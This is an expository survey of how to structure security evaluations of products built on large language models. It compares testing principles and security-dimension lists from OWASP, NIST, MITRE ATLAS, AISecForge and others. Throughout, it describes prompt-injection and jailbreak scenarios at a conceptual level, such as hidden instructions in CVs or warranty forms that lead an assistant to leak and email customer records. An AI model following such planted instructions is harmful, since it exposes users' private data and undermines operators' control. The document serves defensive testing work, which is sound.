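# Structured security evaluation of large language models: testing principles and security dimensions

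## What is being tested when a language model's security is evaluated?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it by predicting one likely token (a small piece of text) at a time. Companies build these models into products that answer customers, summarise email, write code and operate other software. In a security evaluation, testers look for ways an attacker could use such a product to cause harm, for instance by getting it to reveal private records or take an unauthorised action. The evaluation is structured if the testers follow written rules about how to test (testing principles) and a written list of areas to test (security dimensions), so that other people can repeat the work and see what it left out. AISecForge, an open methodology on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, puts its principles and dimensions in separate documents.

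### The parts of a deployed system

Users nearly always interact with a product that contains a language model, even though people speak of testing "a model". *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a tool that scores job applications for recruiters. With a few additions, this example has all the usual parts of such a product.

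The model is only one part of the product. Developers start every conversation with a system prompt, which contains instructions in ordinary language that set out the model's job and its limits. When a recruiter asks about a candidate, the software finds the relevant documents and pastes them into the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Tools turn the model's output into actions, such as querying a database or emailing the candidate. Memory carries notes from one session into the next. Filters, which are often models themselves, check the input and output text. If the software also feeds the result of each action back to the model, so that the model's output determines the next step, the product is an agent.

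A language model receives instructions and data as one run of text. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many of the weaknesses of products built on these models to this lack of separate channels, which lets an attacker who controls some of the data slip instructions into it. David C adds that the model does not distinguish internally between instructions and data either, since it only ever predicts the next token.

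How much harm this can do depends on the rest of the product. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes the work of Microsoft's in-house attack team, points out that the same model could help with creative writing in one product and summarise patient records in another, where a failure would do far more harm. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) adds that an attack string that does nothing in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database.

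Some weaknesses do not involve the model. In one video-processing product, the Microsoft team found an outdated copy of FFmpeg, common video software, that could let a malicious file reach the company's internal resources. Prompting the model would not have revealed this flaw. In another operation, the team used prompts to learn the names of internal functions, planted instructions that led the model to write a script calling those functions, and then ran the script to extract private user data.

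A security evaluation should therefore assess the system under test, which is the exact combination of model, settings, instructions, data sources, tools and filters that the testers examined. For the recruiting tool, that might be a dated version of the model with the employer's system prompt, read access to the folder of CVs, and the email tool switched on. Switching the email tool off would make it a different system, with a different result.

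### Weaknesses, attackers and attacks

Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as a weakness in a system's design, implementation, integration or operation that someone can exploit or trigger by accident. The recruiting tool has one if text in a CV can make it send email to any address. Natanzi and Tang distinguish a vulnerability from an attack, which is a deliberate act, and from risk, which combines likelihood, exposure and impact.

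The definition is harder to apply than it looks. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), whose paper *garak* describes a widely used scanning tool of the same name, call the notion of an AI vulnerability nebulous. They reason that an attack involves a conflict with what the application's builder intended, so nobody can identify an attack without knowing the builder's policy. For example, discussing drug doses may be part of a hospital chatbot's job but against the rules for a toy shop's chatbot. Testers without a written policy have to invent one, and they may invent different ones.

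The attacker also needs to be defined carefully, in a threat model that states who attacks, what they want, what they know and can do, and what counts as success. For the recruiting tool, the attacker could be an applicant who can submit a single CV, cannot see the system prompt, and succeeds if the tool recommends an interview. NIST groups attackers' aims into four categories: disrupting the service, corrupting its output, obtaining restricted information, and bypassing limits on what the system may produce. It also classifies attackers by what they control, which may be the queries, the documents that the system will read, part of the training data, or the model itself. The applicant controls a document and wants to corrupt the output, so a test built around the applicant reveals very little about whether a recruiter could use queries to obtain restricted information.

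Five kinds of attack or failure come up constantly.

| Term | Meaning | Example in the recruiting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A user gets the model to do what its developer has told it to refuse | A recruiter presents a request as fiction and gets a harassing message that the model would otherwise decline to write |
| Direct prompt injection | A user types instructions that the model follows as if they came from the product's operator | A recruiter overrides the employer's standing rule against ranking candidates by age |
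| Indirect prompt injection | An attacker's instructions arrive in a document, web page or tool result, and the model follows them | An applicant hides text in a CV that tells the model to recommend an interview |
| Data leakage | The system reveals information to someone with no right to it | The tool shows a recruiter the salary records of another department |
| Poisoning | An attacker alters the data from which the model learns or on which the system later relies | Someone plants web pages that a developer collects for training, so that a chosen phrase in a CV raises its score |

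The categories overlap. As Natanzi and Tang use the terms, jailbreaking means getting a model to break a safety policy, while prompt injection concerns whose instructions the model follows, so an attacker may use prompt injection to jailbreak a model. Asking who is harmed helps distinguish them, because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but, as NIST observes, is often the victim of indirect injection.

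The terms "data leakage" and "poisoning" also each cover problems in several parts of the system. Information can leak from the model's training data, the document store, memory or logs, and the remedies differ. Training a model to memorise less does not stop a search index from returning files the user has no right to see. A claim to have tested for leakage is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which part was tested.

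An evaluation also needs a judge, which is the person, program or model that decides whether each attack worked. A simple judge is a script that searches the tool's output for a fake phone number that the testers planted. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful, so 12 successes in 200 attempts give a rate of 6%. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threat model, the judge and the number of attempts.

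### Security and safety

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent: safety means avoiding unintended harm, and security means resisting deliberate attack. The paper gives the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental corruption. But an adversary can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so protecting against attack requires a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car can be safe in normal traffic but vulnerable to remote hijacking, and a medical system can protect its records well but give biased advice. Safety and security also affect each other, since a hijacked car may crash.

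Published frameworks differ on where security ends and safety begins. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety matter. Natanzi and Tang include safety and fairness among their security objectives, alongside the traditional ones of confidentiality, integrity and availability. garak is presented as a security framework, but its probes include tests for toxic language and for false answers to unanswerable questions, neither of which requires an attacker.

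Bullwinkel and colleagues instead separate security from safety by impact. They classify stolen data and credentials as security impacts, and hateful or illegal content as a safety impact regardless of who caused it. A jailbreak that produces disinformation therefore counts as a safety issue. Lin and colleagues would classify the same event as a security issue because someone caused it deliberately. Two reports with identical findings could therefore show quite different totals for security and safety.

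Intent seems the more useful distinction for a tester because it determines what the test has to simulate. A safety test can sample ordinary use, while a security test has to assume an opponent who is looking for the worst case. Ordinary use is still worth testing in a security evaluation. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user comes across it than when an attacker works to extract it.

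### Benchmarks, red-team exercises and penetration tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a fixed way of scoring the answers. For example, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) assembled five benchmarks covering six categories of risk, including fraud, violence and harassment, and ran them on 24 models in 2024. A benchmark is good for comparing models because they all get the same questions. However, it can only measure harms that someone has thought to write questions about, and it usually doesn't account for the product around the model.

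In a red-team exercise, people imitate an adversary with a goal. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* traces the term from Cold War military simulations, in which the enemy side was red, to computer security. NVIDIA describes AI red teaming as a search that values novelty over repeatability. Red teaming can prove that a failure is possible, including one that nobody had imagined. It gives a poor estimate of how often the failure occurs, and a team that finds nothing may have been unlucky or short of time.

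The term "red teaming" is also used more broadly now. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, thousands of people signed up to try to make eight models misbehave, which the organisers called red teaming. Some experts cited by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, consider this sort of prompting closer to stress testing. Much red teaming is now automated. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes a typical set-up in which one model attacks a second and a third acts as judge. With a fixed list of prompts, this set-up is hard to distinguish from a benchmark.

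A penetration test checks whether an attacker can get into the software through its servers, access controls, interfaces or libraries. It can show that a particular route is open, as with the outdated video component at Microsoft. *AI security testing*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, treats conventional penetration testing and AI security testing as separate strategies and recommends combining them. For agents, the guide extends penetration testing to the model's reasoning, so the scope of penetration testing is changing.

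In practice, AI red teams and conventional red teams have worked largely separately. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. None of the conventional papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning the surrounding system or analysing it for vulnerabilities. Attackers take whichever route is weakest, so a product that has passed only one kind of test may still be easy to attack by the other route. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) accordingly treats red teaming as one part of broader testing and evaluation.

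### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

Language models disrupt nearly every step of conventional software testing. A conventional test pairs an input with the output the programmer expects, and it gives the same result until someone changes the code. If the test fails, an engineer finds the faulty line, corrects it, and keeps the test in case the fault returns.

Most products choose each token partly at random, so outputs vary and an attack may fail nine times and work on the tenth. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that even after a team gets a harmful answer, it may not know how likely the same prompt is to produce another, why the prompt worked, or which similar prompts would work too. By contrast, conventional flaws are usually reproducible and explainable, and their severity is easier to grade.

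A language model also accepts unlimited inputs. Ordinary programs accept vast numbers of inputs too, but testers can often read the code to see which ones the program treats alike. They can't learn this from a model's internals. David C warns against defences that block known phrases because an attacker can keep rewording an attack.

SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, was once a serious problem for databases. Developers largely fixed it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database will never run the data as a command. David C thinks prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix, because the model does not separate data from commands, and advises developers to restrict what the system can do once an attack succeeds.

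Sinha and colleagues point out that conventional security also has unpatchable flaws, such as Spectre, a class of weakness in modern processors. The industry copes by blocking specific exploits and adding layers of protection. The contrast with language models is therefore one of degree, but it still affects what a retest can prove. If a developer blocks the exact wording in a report, the old attack may fail while the underlying weakness remains.

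Derczynski and colleagues note that providers also update live hosted models, sometimes from one day to the next, so a customer's test results may describe a system that no longer exists. New attacks can also make results outdated even if the model hasn't changed. NIST cautions that an evaluation reflects a single moment and may understate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could find.

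### What goes wrong without structure

The online text *Infrastructure for Comprehensive Model Evaluation in Adversarial Settings* proposes a framework called FRAME and lists three consequences of testing without a common method: incomparable results, untested areas, and work that only reacts to known attacks. The text is a weak source, since stray chatbot phrases suggest that a model wrote part of it, but other sources support all three claims.

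*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical jailbreaking methods with success rates of 65% and 40%. If the two rates use different definitions of success, comparing them is like comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another, and a larger sample would not make the comparison valid.

Safety testing of leading models had documented gaps in 2024. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and researchers had used only 12 on the leading models. Their own table covers 24 models and five well-known benchmarks, and 13 of the models had no earlier recorded result on any of the five. These benchmarks test safety in the broad sense, and newer models have long since replaced the ones listed, so the figures don't describe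 current coverage. They do show that a reader could infer little from the absence of reported problems, since a model might not have been tested.

Derczynski and colleagues describe the incentive to react to known attacks. Defenders work to score well against published weaknesses and pay less attention to whether the defence generalises, while attackers design around it. Written rules for testing help with the first complaint, and a written list of areas to test helps with the second. The third, reacting to known attacks, is harder to fix because people compile such lists largely from attacks they have already seen.

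## Which testing principles do the frameworks share, and what does each require?

Several organisations have published rules for testing AI systems, and five sets of these rules are relevant to the security of language models. None of the five is a binding standard. They range from a government body's advice to a self-published online text, but they have much in common.

### Where the principles come from

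FRAME comes from *Infrastructure for Comprehensive Model Evaluation in Adversarial Settings*, a text by the group behind AISecForge. It has six principles: systematic coverage, reproducibility, evidence-based assessment, realistic exploitation, a link to defence, and ethical conduct. Both FRAME and AISecForge are self-published, and the group asserts each principle in a single sentence, with no supporting argument or experiment. The abstract claims extensive testing of leading models, but the text presents dozens of formulas as laws without any accompanying measurements. In one, the chance of detecting a gradual shift of perspective falls with the square root of the number of steps. The text also asserts that improving security in one area necessarily creates weaknesses in others, an important claim that nobody has demonstrated. FRAME is a reasonable checklist, but it is weak evidence for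 any claim that no other source supports.

The most distinctive principle of OWASP's AI Testing Guide is that security alone is not sufficient. *OWASP AI Testing Guide Explained*, an article from the training company Practical DevSecOps, describes privacy and responsible AI as further domains to test. The tests that OWASP lists accordingly include biased content and over-reliance on AI as well as prompt injection. The guide is a community project with 24 contributors, separate from the OWASP guide that recommends combining penetration testing with AI security testing. OWASP classes the Testing Guide as an early-stage "incubator" project, while the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* gives flagship status to the AI Exchange and the GenAI Security Project.

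The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has more experience behind it. This UK government body had already tested the safeguards of several leading systems, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it consulted developers on the principles. The advice predates 14 February 2025, the day the institute changed its name from AI Safety Institute. It recommends five steps to developers:

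1. State what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they must stop, and what the developer is assuming. For example, a usage policy that forbids cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model.
2. List the safeguards. System safeguards stop people who have access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards keep attackers out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time.
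3. Gather evidence that the safeguards work, for instance from red teaming, fixed datasets and automated attacks, and have third parties either collect the evidence or assess it.
4. Plan regular retests, since new jailbreaks may defeat safeguards that were strong enough at launch.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, write down the justification, and let relevant outsiders criticise it.

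The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template for developers to fill in. Its steps cover misuse, in which a user tries to get harmful information or actions from a model, and exclude the theft of models. The steps need some adapting to fit the case of an applicant who hides instructions in a CV, because the applicant is attacking the recruiter who uses the tool.

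NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened the US agency's draft NIST AI 800-2 to public comment in January 2026. The draft has three stages: define the objectives and select benchmarks, implement and run the evaluation, and analyse and report the results. The practices are voluntary and cover only automated benchmarks. According to the draft, as quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), they mainly concern capability, meaning how well a model performs tasks, but many also apply to properties such as robustness. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version.

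In July 2026, *Best Practice*, a guide to automated evaluation from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still used the draft as its current reference. The network's ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. The guide explicitly excludes red-team testing and agent testing, so security testers can take general rules of measurement from these two documents but very little about attackers. Some of the rules have regulatory backing. *Best Practice* cites the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires a result to have internal validity (it reflects the model rather than a flaw in the test), external validity (it holds under real conditions) and reproducibility (others can obtain it again).

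Only *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) derives its principles from an experiment. It audits three methods for getting language models to write secure code, changing the wording around each task to see whether the protection holds. It draws seven principles from the failures, six about testing and the last about building better methods. The evidence is direct, but the joint tests of security and function covered only Python, and the models, such as CodeLlama-7B and GPT-3.5, were old by 2026.

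The OWASP principle above is about what to test, while the other four sets of principles, compared in the table below, are mostly about how to test. A dash means that the principle is not stated in that set.

| Principle | FRAME | AI Security Institute | NIST draft | Tessa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the aim and the attacker | Realistic threat scenarios | Requirements, attackers and assumptions | Evaluation objectives | Explicit threat model |
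| Show what the testing covered | Systematic coverage | List of safeguards | Benchmarks matched to objectives | Results by weakness and by attack |
| Use evidence that fits the claim | Demonstrated impact | Several kinds of evidence | Benchmarks matched to objectives | Several checks that must all agree |
| Let others repeat the work | Controlled, documented tests | Documented evidence | Recorded settings, shared data | – |
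| Limit the conclusions | – | Written justification | Qualified claims | Variation and failures as well as averages |
| Attack the system deliberately | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Retest regularly | – | Yes | – | – |
| Link findings to defences | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Handle findings responsibly | Disclosure principles | Redacted public versions | – | – |

### The common core as requirements

The first five rows list the principles the frameworks share. Most of these principles are worded too vaguely for anyone to tell whether a tester has broken them. "Reproducibility", for example, could require anything from a saved spreadsheet to a full copy of the system. The next table restates each principle as a requirement that an outsider could check, using the recruiting tool as the example.

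| Principle | What an outsider checks | A report that meets it | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim and attacker | A plan dated before the first test names the attacker, the attacker's access and what counts as success | "An applicant who submits one CV and cannot see the system prompt should not be able to make the tool recommend an interview" | "We tested the tool for prompt injection" |
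| Coverage | The report lists the parts of the system and marks those the team did not test | It lists CV uploads, chat and email as tested and memory as untested | It calls the testing comprehensive |
| Evidence | The report gives the judge's rule and how often people agreed with its verdicts | A script searches sent emails for a planted phone number, and two people check a sample of its verdicts | A script counts an attack as failed whenever the reply contains an apology |
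| Repeatability | Another team can rebuild the system and rerun the attacks from the records | The records hold the model version, system prompt, tool permissions and every attempt | The records hold a screenshot of one successful attack |
| Conclusions | Each conclusion points to a result and keeps its conditions | "12 of 200 CVs with hidden instructions led the tool to recommend an interview" | "The tool is 94% secure" |

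The date on the plan matters because a team that has already seen its results can pick a definition of success that makes those results look good. The International Network therefore tells evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run anything. Tessa and colleagues give SVEN, one of the three methods in the audit, as an example of work without a threat model. Its developers described their work as adversarial testing but never formally defined the adversary, so readers could not tell which attacks SVEN was supposed to withstand. On one model, a code scanner had rated 93.7% of SVEN's output secure. The rate fell by 13 percentage points when the auditors reversed the safety advice in the comments around the code, for instance by changing advice to validate inputs into advice not to validate them.

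Coverage is harder to check, since no one has a complete list of weaknesses to compare the work against. Derczynski and colleagues consider it impossible to know every vulnerability of even a single model. FRAME nonetheless claims to map the complete range of attacks, which no outsider could confirm. Outsiders can check whether the team tested everything on a stated list or said where it did not. The network similarly asks evaluators to specify their scope and acknowledge what they excluded.

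The evidence requirement has the best experimental support. PromSec, one of the methods that Tessa and colleagues audited, rewrites code repeatedly until an automated scanner finds no more faults or PromSec reaches a limit. CodeQL, which scans code for dangerous patterns without running it, rated 98.5% of PromSec's output secure. The auditors then ran the code against unit tests that checked whether it worked and whether it was safe. They found that 60% of the output did not work, and only 13.3% was both working and secure. Broken code tends to pass a scanner because it contains few of the patterns the scanner looks for. When the auditors reworded the tasks as informal questions from a novice, CodeQL's rating rose to 99.6%, while the share of working, secure code fell to 4.8%.

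Tessa and colleagues recommend counting code as secure only if every scanner and test agrees. They report that 15.5% of PromSec's output passed every check, including the unit tests, but this cannot be right if only 13.3% passed the unit tests. The unit-test figures add up, so they are more reliable than the combined figures.

The same problem arises outside code generation. A recruiting tool that rejected every applicant would never follow a hidden instruction to recommend an interview, so it would score perfectly on a test that counted only successful attacks. Testers should therefore report how well the product does its ordinary job too. They should also check the judge, because an apology in the reply is poor evidence that an attack failed. The tool could apologise and still send the email. The network advises validating automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

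The frameworks' guidance on repeatability is mostly about keeping records. AISecForge recommends recording all attempts, including unsuccessful ones. The NIST draft goes further and describes the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. A Princeton University study of 14 models supports this practice. Reading the transcripts from a customer service benchmark showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, which the final scores would not have revealed.

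When evaluators compare two systems, the network recommends that they always keep the scoring the same but let the prompts vary if they want to know the best each model can do, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. The security equivalent would be to use the same judge for two recruiting tools and let the attackers adapt to each tool.

The last core principle is to report results under each attack and include empty outputs in the averages, as Tessa and colleagues ask. SafeCoder, the third method in their audit, returned an output for only 45.7% of the tasks in the novice's wording. Of all the outputs it should have produced, 1.3% were working and secure. Excluding the empty ones would have raised that figure to 2.8% without any change in the code.

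### Principles that only some frameworks hold

The NIST draft and the network's guide don't include deliberate attack as a principle because they are not about security evaluation. In a security evaluation, it is a core principle, since a product can do well on questions from cooperative users and still fail the first time someone tries to break it.

Only the UK institute, of the four, makes regular retesting a separate step, which also seems worth adopting generally. An outsider can check it if the report names a date, or an event such as a new model version, after which its results expire. The institute's emphasis on third parties is more demanding because outside reviewers cost money. Some details of safeguards are also commercially sensitive, so the institute accepts that not everyone involved needs to see everything.

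FRAME's link to defence could lead testers to favour flaws that someone knows how to fix. Prompt injection may have no complete fix, but a buyer still needs to know about it. A safer version of the principle would require testers to propose a change for each finding or state that they don't know of one.

Two of FRAME's principles also conflict somewhat. Systematic coverage calls for testing everything on the list, while realistic exploitation calls for concentrating on weaknesses that attackers could use in practice. A team that applies the second principle too early will skip attacks that look far-fetched, some of which may work. It makes more sense to test widely first, then use realism to decide which findings are most urgent.

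Unlike the other principles, OWASP's principle that security is not sufficient extends testing beyond security. For example, a recruiting tool can resist every attack and still discriminate against older applicants. Whether a security evaluation should cover such problems depends on what its reader wants to know. If the team leaves them out, the coverage requirement obliges it to say so in the report.

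### Fixed tests or open exploration?

Results are easier to reproduce with a fixed set of tests, which a developer can rerun after a repair. But attackers don't limit themselves to a fixed set, and Derczynski and colleagues argued in 2024 that benchmarks are not a productive way to evaluate security.

Derczynski and colleagues argue that benchmarks cover only known weaknesses, whereas organisations bring in red teams to find what a system's builders have missed. They add that a single score for toxicity or danger means little across products with different rules.

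They also describe how public test sets become outdated. Developers fix the particular problems a set tests for, and its questions may end up in the training data. Scores keep rising while less and less of the set resembles current attacks. They compare this to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits for testing image recognition, which became less representative of the real task as researchers tuned their methods to it.

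Their scanning tool, garak, includes an alternative. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on conversations in which people had led other models into harmful replies, then had it generate its own attacks on new targets. It drew toxic replies from all seven models they tried, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B. All of these models are now obsolete, so the rates are only of historical interest. They acknowledged that developers had used the same conversations to train models to behave better. The attacker was therefore learning from outdated material, which suggests that automated exploration can also go out of date.

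The argument against benchmarks seems right about what a pass can prove, but it goes too far. A failure on an old test still shows that an attacker could succeed with an attack already in circulation. Exploration is also poor at showing whether a repair worked. If one team finds nine flaws in March and another finds four in June, the product may have improved, or the second team may have been less skilled. Derczynski and colleagues themselves complain that ad hoc red teaming is hard to replicate and depends on the tester's skill and creativity. Most of garak's probes still follow a set plan, and the adaptive ones were added to make up for that plan's limits.

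Tests can stay useful for longer if testers keep the questions secret. The network recommends private questions or answers to reduce the risk that a model has trained on them. In *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, PYMNTS describes a voluntary NIST programme that runs models on blind test data, starting with a small number of datasets. However, outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes.

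Doing both is better, with a share of the effort reserved for each. AISecForge recommends running standard tests for a baseline before specialised ones, and the network suggests that evaluators combine automated tests with other kinds in layers. Suppose a team can run 1,000 attacks on the recruiting tool. It might assign 600 to a fixed set and 400 to people who follow whatever looks promising. The fixed set gives a success rate that the team can compare with last year's, and the exploration gives a list of new flaws. The team shouldn't pool the results, because explorers who find an opening will keep returning to it, which inflates the rate. The team can then add a test for each new flaw to the fixed set for the next round.

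None of the frameworks offers evidence for a particular split, so 60 to 40 is only an example. A new kind of product with no test history probably needs more exploration than a minor update to an old one. The split should be in the plan before testing starts, because exploration has no obvious end and is easy to cut when time runs short.

### Publish the attack or tell the developer first?

Reproducibility also conflicts with ethical conduct. Another team cannot rerun an attack without its text, but publishing the text makes it available to attackers too. FRAME calls for testers to follow responsible disclosure principles but does not specify any, so nearly any behaviour would meet this requirement.

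When Derczynski and colleagues released garak, they accepted that it might at first help malicious users, but expected it to improve security overall, as long as people report what they find. Their precedent is conventional computer security, where releasing working exploits has motivated research into defences. They also restrict the tool to authorised users, and an outsider can check a user's authorisation by asking for the written permission.

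How far the precedent applies depends on whether defenders can act on a report before attackers do. An outdated video component has a newer version, and publication pressures its owner to install it. A general prompt injection method may have no complete fix, in which case publication helps attackers for longer. However, customers who do not know about the problem cannot restrict what the product is allowed to do, which may be their only protection.

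A team can divide the material here too. The UK institute suggests sharing the full justification with relevant third parties and publishing a version that may be redacted. For the recruiting tool, the public report could contain the threat model, the judge's rule, the number of attempts and the results, while the developer and an independent reviewer also receive the CVs with the hidden instructions. An outsider can check this if the report gives the date on which the team told the developer, names the reviewer, and states when or on what condition the rest will be published. A report fails the test if it withholds its attacks "for safety" and nobody else has seen them, or if it publishes a working attack on a live product before the developer knows about it.

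Delaying the release of the attack texts also keeps them out of training data, so the team can use them in its fixed set for longer.

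## What are the security dimensions, and where do the lists come from?

Several organisations publish lists of security dimensions, sometimes called risks, threats, tests or tactics. The lists cover many of the same attacks but look very different, mainly because they sort weaknesses by different things, such as the technique an attacker uses, the part of the system that fails, or the harm that follows. A list's basis of classification is what it sorts by.

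A hypothetical finding makes the lists easier to compare. A shop's support staff use an assistant that retrieves documents customers send in, looks up customer records and emails replies. An attacker sends in a warranty form with a hidden instruction. When an employee asks the assistant to deal with the claim, the software retrieves the form and the model follows the instruction, looking up another customer's record and emailing it to the attacker.

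### What each list sorts by

AISecForge has six dimensions, defined on four different bases: linguistic patterns, contextual boundaries, system prompt extraction, multi-turn attacks, multimodal attacks and tool use. Linguistic patterns and contextual boundaries are defined by attack technique. In the same group's FRAME, linguistic attacks exploit wording, while contextual attacks create a false setting, for instance by claiming authority. Multi-turn and multimodal attacks are defined by the form of the interaction, with the attack spread over several messages or placed in an image or recording. System prompt extraction is defined by what the attacker obtains, and tool use by the part of the system involved.

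The OWASP AI Testing Guide sorts by system layer. OWASP released version 1.0 in November 2025, according to Srivastava, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. OWASP lists 32 tests in it:

- The application layer has 14 tests, for problems such as prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data.
- The model layer has seven, including one for membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data.
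- The infrastructure layer has six, including supply chain tampering.
- The data layer has five, including training data exposure.

Within a layer, the tests cover different kinds of things. The application layer includes a technique (indirect prompt injection), a harm (sensitive data leak) and a general quality (content bias). Poisoning tests are split across two layers. The tests for poisoned training sets and for poisoning a running model are in the model layer, but the test for poisoning during fine-tuning, a later round of training on narrower data, is in the infrastructure layer.

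NIST's taxonomy, set out by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), sorts attacks by the attacker, using the categories of aims and access described earlier. The OECD's entry on *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) lists the taxonomy's bases as the stage of the system's life cycle and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The taxonomy classifies each attack on all of these. The knowledge required can change how worrying a finding is, since more people can carry out an attack that requires no knowledge of the system's internals than one that requires the name of an internal function.

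Natanzi and Tang do something similar for the research literature. They record five things about each attack: the life-cycle stage, the security objective under threat, the attacker's capability, the mechanism, and the layer of defence. Their life cycle has eight stages, from data collection to maintenance, so poisoning the original training data and poisoning a document store get different entries.

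MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), from the US research organisation MITRE, sorts threats by what attackers do. Infosecurity Magazine describes it as a taxonomy of threats specific to AI. Its main headings, called tactics, are steps in an attack, such as initial access, execution, data collection and exfiltration (getting the data out).

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks. The current edition came out in August 2026. In the table below, a dash means that the category was not on the list that year.

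| Category in 2026 | Meaning | 2026 | 2025 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The model follows an attacker's instructions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals confidential data | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Supply chain | An outside component, such as a downloaded model, is flawed | 4 | 3 | 5 |
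| Data and model poisoning | An attacker alters the data or the model | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or blocks the service | 6 | 10 | 4, as model denial of service |
| Misinformation | False output misleads people or triggers a wrong action | 7 | 9 | 9, as overreliance |
| Hidden context exposure | A user extracts material that the system keeps out of view | 8 | 7, as system prompt leakage | – |
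| Vector and embedding weaknesses | The searchable document store has flaws | 9 | 8 | – |
| Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output unchecked | 10 | 5 | 2 |

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Its risks include goal hijacking, tool misuse and privilege abuse, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, the older LLM list covers the model as a component of an application, while the agentic list covers it as an actor. The shop's assistant is arguably both, so its testers would need both lists.

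*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf et al., 2026) sorts tests by the property they measure. The platform runs 46 tests, grouped into nine services under three dimensions. Safety and reliability covers hallucination, code security, safety alignment and over-refusal (declining harmless requests). Security and robustness covers adversarial inputs, jailbreaks and unfamiliar inputs. Privacy and fairness covers bias and the privacy of models and data. The sorting is not fully consistent, since the paper defines code vulnerabilities as a security matter but puts the code security service under safety.

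### The leaked record in every list

| List | Where the leaked record goes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AISecForge | Contextual boundaries, tool use | The model obeyed text from a document and then used its tools |
| OWASP AI Testing Guide | Indirect prompt injection, sensitive data leak, runtime exfiltration | The tests cover the way in, the harm and the way out |
| NIST taxonomy (Vassilev and colleagues) | Deployment stage, restricted information, control of a document, little inside knowledge | The attack has a value on each basis |
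| MITRE ATLAS | Initial access, execution, collection, exfiltration | The form arrives, the model obeys it, the assistant finds the record and the email leaves |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency | The categories cover the cause, the harm and the permissions that allowed it |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Goal hijacking, tool misuse, possibly privilege abuse | The attacker redirected the assistant, which misused its access |
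| aiXamine (Deniz and colleagues) | No good place; model and data privacy is closest | The simulated attacker can only query the model directly |

A single failure can therefore appear several times in one report. Suppose the team submits 200 forms with hidden instructions. The model follows the instructions in 40 forms, puts another customer's details in a draft reply in 25 of those cases, and sends ten of the drafts. Using the OWASP tests, the team could report 40 failures for indirect prompt injection, 25 for sensitive data leaks and ten for runtime exfiltration. The reported failures add up to 75, although only 40 forms had any effect and only ten records reached the attacker.

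The overlap is still useful for diagnosis. If the developer stops the assistant from sending email without approval, exfiltration might fall to zero while the model still obeys 40 of the forms. Reporting only one figure would hide either the repair or the remaining weakness. It makes sense to give each finding one identifier and as many labels as apply, then count identifiers for the total. Natanzi and Tang also don't treat attack names as mutually exclusive, because real attacks combine several of them.

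A list with only one basis has less overlap but leaves gaps. ATLAS describes attackers, so it does not naturally cover an assistant that sends a customer's record to the wrong person by mistake. A list of harms would include the mistake but group it with the warranty form attack under "data leak", although the two need different tests.

A list that mixes bases can still have gaps. AISecForge has a dimension for extracting the system prompt but none for extracting customer data. A team could file the leaked record under contextual boundaries and tool use, and readers of its summary would not learn that personal data had leaked. None of the 32 titles in the OWASP guide mentions long conversations or images, so a team working from the titles alone might test neither.

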